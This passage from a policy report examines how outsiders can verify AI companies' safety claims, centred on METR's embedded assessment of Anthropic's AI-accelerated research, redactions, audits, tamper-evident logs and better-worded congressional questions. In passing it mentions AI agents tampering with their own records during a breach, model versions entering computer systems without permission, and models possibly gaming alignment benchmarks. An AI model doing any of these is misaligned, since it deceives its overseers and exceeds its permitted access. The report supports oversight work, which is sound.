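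| Tamper-evident logs | Regular "fingerprints" of the log, and later the log itself | Whether anyone has altered a record | False entries, and events that nobody logged |
| Certification by an officer | None | Who is responsible for the statement | Whether the statement is true |

METR's work at Anthropic, which relied mainly on records and interviews, is the best public example of how much an outsider can learn. On 5 November 2026, METR published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* and its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. It found that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research more than the company's public report in August had suggested. But Anthropic removed most of the key evidence from METR's text, so readers have to take a lot on trust.

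### Repeating a test on the released model

If a company writes that its model refused 97 per cent of 2,000 requests for help with weapons, a researcher who sends 200 new requests of the same kind should see it refuse roughly 95 to 99 per cent. A result of 90 per cent would be very unlikely to be due to chance. The claim might be wrong, but the company might also have changed the model, or the new requests might be harder.

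Testing for dangerous abilities takes more time and more help from the company. Before Anthropic released Claude Mythos 5.1, METR (2026) had ten business days to test it and could see the model's reasoning. METR still based its assessment mainly on what Anthropic provided: scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and an interview with one employee. Anthropic could also review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

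A company's written answers can make a test more informative. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5, it asked the company to complete an "assurance checklist". According to METR's *Progress Report June-August 2025* (2025), the answers made METR more confident that its results were not misleading. For example, a company can tell whether it trained its model on the test questions, which an outside tester can't easily determine.

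Outsiders can learn little about what happens inside a company by testing its released models. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Mowshowitz (2026) points out that someone who looked only at public models could argue that AI progress had jumped once and otherwise kept its old pace. Anthropic's unreleased models made that argument much harder to defend.

### Reading the records

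METR's staff worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026, with the equivalent of about two and a half people working full time. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that they reviewed data on benchmarks, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They also saw measurements from several stages of training and forecasts for a future model.

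*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR learned when each model became available to most Anthropic employees. These dates were especially useful because they let METR put models Anthropic never released on the same timeline as its public ones.

METR did not try out the unreleased models itself and had not asked to. Anthropic could also decline individual requests, although METR got more access than it had expected.

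The most important limit was that Anthropic dropped one of METR's planned checks before METR reached any conclusion. METR had planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Dropping the check doesn't show that Anthropic had something to hide, but it does show that an evaluator who works with a company's permission can lose access to the records that matter most. A similar check at OpenAI could have settled whether it kept its promise on computing power for safety.

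Records can also expose mistakes that a company doesn't know about. The commentary *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) describes how Anthropic disclosed an eleven-month gap in its classifiers, the automatic filters that look for dangerous requests. Anthropic had not noticed the gap earlier. If a senator had asked during those months whether the filters were working, the company might well have sincerely given a wrong answer.

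### Talking to staff

METR interviewed about fifteen Anthropic employees. One researcher said people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, and that with AI's help they now tried far more. Another said hiring was probably the biggest reason for the faster progress. Interviews are good for finding competing explanations like these, which would not appear in a table of benchmark scores.

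They are much worse for measurement. In October, Anthropic employees who voted in informal Slack polls estimated on average that they worked about 12 times as fast with the company's best internal model. METR treated this as very loose evidence and estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as before. Both figures could be right, since an engineer who writes code 12 times as fast may still have to wait weeks for a model to train.

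A single miscounted answer can also distort a small survey. Anthropic based part of its February 2026 risk report on a survey of 16 employees about what its model could do. METR's review (2026) found that Anthropic had counted one missing answer, 6 per cent of the survey, as a "no". METR also objected to how Anthropic had framed the questions. It accepted the report's conclusion that the risk was very low because of other evidence, such as METR's own tests, and wrote that it would probably have rejected the conclusion on the report's evidence alone.

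Interviews only work if staff can speak freely. In October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers after a dispute that partly concerned contact with METR, and this may make employees elsewhere more careful. California's whistleblower protections don't cover conversations with outside evaluators. An evaluator should at least be able to choose whom to interview and hold the interviews without a manager in the room.

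### What the August risk report understated

METR's main measurement came from Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. METR estimated that after October 2025, Anthropic's scores rose about 1.9 times as fast as they had since March 2024, with a range of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable ways of analysing the data gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and adding other companies' models reduced the estimate to 1.4.

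METR's overall judgement also relied on evidence that it couldn't publish. Most of the team thought that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as before, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them. They were confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause, and tentatively guessed that AI accounted for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, adds that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the speed-up from growing further over the next year.

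In its public report of 14 August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had significantly sped up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR also read the private version, which was less definite, according to Brinsa. Anthropic's central estimate was just below two. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

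METR calculated from the private report's figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators pointed to a speed-up of 1.97. It suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two", and it was right. Anthropic's public sentence was defensible, because 1.97 is less than 2, but most readers would have imagined a much lower figure. They also could not have known that Anthropic considered a higher figure plausible.

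METR agreed with Anthropic that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe. But METR thought it "plausible" that they had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. Ajeya Cotra of METR, whom Mowshowitz quotes, went further and concluded from METR's findings that Anthropic had passed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration". Five days after METR published, Anthropic told investors that it had met its threshold for AI-accelerated progress, though the main reason it gave was its expectations about future models.

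A senator who knew none of this could have exposed the problem in August by asking for the company's central estimate, the range it considered plausible, and the main reasons it might be wrong.

### When the main evidence is secret

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information, and it removed what METR called "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". This included important intermediate measurements, estimates of progress in algorithms, and details of possible bottlenecks and forecasts. Anthropic said it did not want confidential details to help rival developers move faster. Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, acknowledged that the redactions made METR's work harder to check.

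The reason is plausible. If Anthropic has found a better way to train models, publishing the details would help its rivals and could speed up the race that worries METR. But a company that wanted to hide something embarrassing could give the same reason, and outside readers can't tell which pages were withheld for which purpose.

METR published a table of the evidence it could and could not discuss, so readers know roughly what is missing. It also warned readers that they would have to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

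A text without redactions is not necessarily more trustworthy. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, reported that Anthropic removed nothing from their review. But they had seen only the company's internal risk report, so there was less to remove, and Anthropic could have vetoed the whole review. A review is more encouraging when the evaluator sees a lot and can still publish what matters. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, which covered four companies, states that, apart from exceptions it marked, no redacted information was important to its conclusions. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), METR saw the full and the redacted drafts and judged the redactions justified on balance.

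A reader can start by checking what the public evidence shows without relying on the evaluator's word. In the November assessment, the public evidence supports the claim that Anthropic's progress has sped up fairly well, but gives much weaker support for a figure as high as two. Any further confidence depends on how much the reader trusts METR.

Suppose a reader thinks, from the public evidence, that there is a 50 per cent chance that Anthropic's progress has nearly doubled. The reader also believes that METR, which has seen the secret evidence, would report a doubling 80 per cent of the time if it were true and 20 per cent of the time if it were false. If METR reports a doubling, the reader should raise the chance to 80 per cent. A reader who thinks METR would report a doubling 40 per cent of the time if it were false should raise it only to 67 per cent.

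There are reasons to trust METR here. According to Mowshowitz, its team had not expected such a large acceleration, so it was not simply confirming what it already believed. METR also complained about the redactions even though it acknowledged that doing so could affect its future access to companies. One reason for caution is that a member of the team was offered a job at Anthropic during talks with the company. METR disclosed the offer, the person declined it, and a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work.

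How far a committee should rely on secret evidence also depends on what it will use the conclusion for. The committee can reasonably hold a hearing or ask to see the evidence in response to a warning based on secret evidence, because a false alarm would do little harm. But it would have a poor reason to stop asking questions if all it had was a reassurance based on evidence it couldn't see.

### Audits, and who pays for them

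An auditor checks a company's conduct against a written standard and gives an opinion. AI safety often has no agreed standard. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that talk of "verifying" and "auditing" is premature because companies don't make structured, standardised claims about risk that anyone can cleanly prove or disprove. The auditors whom six companies agreed to hire under the White House accord will face this problem, and may have only the companies' own rules to check against.

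The word "audited" can cover very different amounts of work. Accountants address this by offering different levels of assurance. In a review, an accountant makes limited checks and reports that nothing suggested the accounts were wrong. In a full audit, the accountant must gather enough evidence to state that the accounts are right in all important respects.

*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes something similar for AI developers, with four "AI Assurance Levels". The lowest is an audit of a system over a limited period. The highest involves continuous checks that should work even if the company tries to deceive the auditor. With such a scale, a company that told a senator it had been "independently audited" would also have to state the level. METR's November assessment went much deeper than the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but fell well short of the top level because Anthropic could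 refuse requests.

Anthropic is trying several arrangements with independent evaluators. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it announced in October that METR staff were getting "employee-like access", and named the biosecurity group SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture as other evaluators. METR took no payment for its November assessment, though it accepted free use of Anthropic's models. Anthropic does pay Accenture. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reported that Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better.

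Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has compared embedded evaluators to the supervisors whom regulators place inside banks. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) objects that METR has too few staff, close social ties to people at AI companies, and only powers that Anthropic can take away. The last objection is the most serious, because a bank can't dismiss its supervisor, whereas Anthropic could drop the check on its computing power. But Gyges wrote in September, and METR has since criticised both Anthropic's public report and its redactions, which shows that METR will contradict the company even though it can't compel Anthropic to do anything.

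There is good evidence from pollution auditing that it matters who chooses and pays the auditor. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories normally hired their own auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes an experiment in which some factories were instead assigned auditors at random. A central fund paid these auditors a fixed fee, and other inspectors rechecked some of their readings. The auditors reported much more truthfully, and the factories then reduced their pollution.

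AI companies could pay into a similar fund, and a government body could assign the auditors. Random assignment would be harder than in Gujarat because only a few organisations have the skills to evaluate a frontier model. But rechecking a sample of an evaluator's work would be possible now and would not require a new law.

### Logs that show tampering

An auditor who arrives in December needs to know that nobody has rewritten July's records. A tamper-evident log lets the auditor check this using a hash, a calculation that turns any text into a short fingerprint. The system calculates each entry's fingerprint from the entry itself and the fingerprint before it. If someone later changes entry 40, its fingerprint changes, and so does every fingerprint after it.

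The company could still recalculate the whole chain, so it has to give an outsider the latest fingerprint regularly, for example every night. The outsider learns nothing about the log's contents. If a committee asks for the log months later, anyone can recalculate the fingerprints and compare them with those the outsider kept.

A sealed log would be a good way to check OpenAI's statement that staff have 30 minutes to show that one of the most serious alerts is false, because it would establish when it recorded each alert and response. It would also have been useful after the Hugging Face breach, when agents had tampered with some of their own records and OpenAI failed to preserve about a tenth of the agent logs. Fingerprints could have shown which entries had existed, though they could not have restored the missing logs.

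The method does nothing about a false entry made at the time, or about a logging system that an engineer has switched off. To catch either, an auditor has to compare the log with other evidence, such as electricity use or computing bills.

### An officer's signature

Executives of public companies have had to certify financial reports since Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The chief executive and the finance chief must sign each annual and quarterly report and certify that they have reviewed it, that as far as they know it contains no important falsehood, and that they have assessed the company's internal controls. An officer who wilfully certifies a false report can go to prison for up to 20 years.

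The signature is useful mainly because a chief executive who could go to prison for signing false figures has a reason to ask managers beforehand whether the figures are right, and to make them sign for their own parts. It also makes it harder for the executive to blame a junior employee later.

The evidence that signatures alone make reports more reliable is mixed. In the summer of 2002, regulators ordered the heads of 947 large companies to swear that their recent accounts were accurate. *Is CEO Certification of Earnings Numbers Value-Relevant?* (Bhattacharya, Groznik and Haslem, 2007) found that investors hardly reacted to whether a company's CEO certified. *Stock Market Reaction to Financial Statement Certification by Bank Holding Company CEOs* (Hirtle, 2006) found that banks' share prices rose when their CEOs signed. Banks are hard for outsiders to understand, so investors may have learned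 more from a signature. AI companies are arguably hard for outsiders to understand too.

Officers also miss many weaknesses in their companies' financial controls. Bedard and Graham (2011), in *Detection and Severity Classifications of Sarbanes-Oxley Section 404 Internal Control Deficiencies*, found that auditors, not the companies, detected about three-quarters of the uncorrected weaknesses. Prosecution can fail too. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive charged under the certification rule. Several of the company's finance chiefs pleaded guilty to taking part in a huge fraud, but Scrushy denied knowing about it and a jury acquitted him in 2005.

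The person who signs an AI company's answer should be close to the facts and should state how they checked them. "I read the July alert log and spoke to the two engineers on call" is much better than "to the best of my knowledge", because an investigator then knows whom to ask and where to start if the statement is wrong.

### Three weak questions, rewritten

Lawmakers can make safeguard claims easier to check by naming the model and the period in each question, and by asking for a quantity, the total it should be compared with, a document, and the name of the person responsible. The examples below concern an invented model, Tern 3.

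A typical question about testing is "How do you test your models before release?" A stronger version would be:

> Your safety framework lists tests for dangerous abilities. How many tests are on the list, and how many of them did you run between 1 March and 31 May 2027 on the exact version of Tern 3 that you released? Please attach the dated test log and name the executive who approved the release.

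The company could answer the first question with "Tern 3 went through our full suite of rigorous evaluations before launch." That sentence would not answer the second question because it leaves out the two numbers requested. If the company ran only 4 of its 11 tests on the released version and relied on an older version's results for the rest, much as Google did for some tests of Gemini 2.5 Pro, it would have to write "4 out of 11" or visibly refuse to answer.

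On model security, a lawmaker might ask, "What steps do you take to protect your model weights?" This would be better:

> Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, how many times did a person or program copy the full weights of Tern 3? How many of those copies did a second person approve beforehand? Please attach the approval rule and monthly totals from the access log, and name the officer responsible for the security of the weights.

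"Access is strictly limited to authorised personnel" would no longer be enough, because anyone with access is authorised in some sense, so the sentence is true of almost any company. If the log shows 340 copies and 290 approvals, the company has to explain the other 50 copies. It could send these figures confidentially.

The weak question about incidents is "Do you report serious safety incidents to the authorities?" A lawmaker could ask instead:

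> Between 1 January and 30 June 2027, how many times did any version of Tern 3, including test versions, enter a computer system without the system owner's permission? How many of those incidents did you report to a government agency within 15 days? Please attach the incident register and name the person who decided whether to report each one.

A company that had reported nothing could truthfully answer, "We notified the authorities of every incident that met the legal threshold." California said that even the Hugging Face breach fell below its threshold. With the new wording, a company that had reported none of its 12 incidents would have to write "0 out of 12".

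The company could evade any of these questions. It could argue about what counts as a copy or an incident, and it may report a total of zero only because nobody was looking. The lawmaker should ask the company to state the definition it used and to say so if it doesn't collect the figure.

### Objections to closer checking

Companies worry that outsiders will leak their secrets or let hackers in. The worry is reasonable, since attackers target evaluators too. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public AI models in March 2026. In May, METR saw attackers probing its systems and trying to reach internal data through a connection it had accidentally exposed. METR believes they got no sensitive information, but it called both incidents near misses.

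The best precaution is to keep the evidence on the company's own computers, where an evaluator can read a log without taking a copy home. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic gave METR's team company equipment and space in its offices. Using a company's computers also lets the company see what the evaluator is reading, which may discourage some searches.

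Evaluators should inspect trade secrets confidentially and publish a summary. METR's November assessment was close to this, but Anthropic decided what had to stay secret. A neutral referee with access to the full text could rule on disputed redactions. A congressional committee could also read the full version, and Mowshowitz supports a proposal to subpoena Anthropic for what it knows. The public summary should include the evaluators' conclusions, any disagreements among them, and what they requested but didn't get.

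The work that checking takes is easy to exaggerate. METR's two and a half people worked for eleven weeks, a little more than half a year's work for one person, and Anthropic staff also spent time helping them. This is very little for a company that trains frontier models, although it could be a lot for a small developer. Because expertise is scarcer than money, it is best to check a few important claims thoroughly instead of everything superficially, and to choose them without telling the company in advance.

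The hardest objection to answer is that companies will learn to produce good numbers without becoming safer. If staff have 30 minutes to clear an alert, they may clear it after 29 minutes without reading it. Cotra has a similar concern that training may simply have taught models to do well on benchmarks for alignment (how well a model's behaviour matches what its developers intend). A test that never changes is the easiest to game, but Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, told TechCrunch that evaluators need repeatable tests, as well as expertise and access.

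Auditors can partly deal with this by reading a random sample of closed alerts, because the company's monthly average would look excellent whether or not staff had judged the alerts correctly. If staff wrongly dismissed one alert in ten, an auditor who read 20 closed alerts would have a 12 per cent chance of finding none of the mistakes. With 50 alerts, the chance falls to about half of one per cent.
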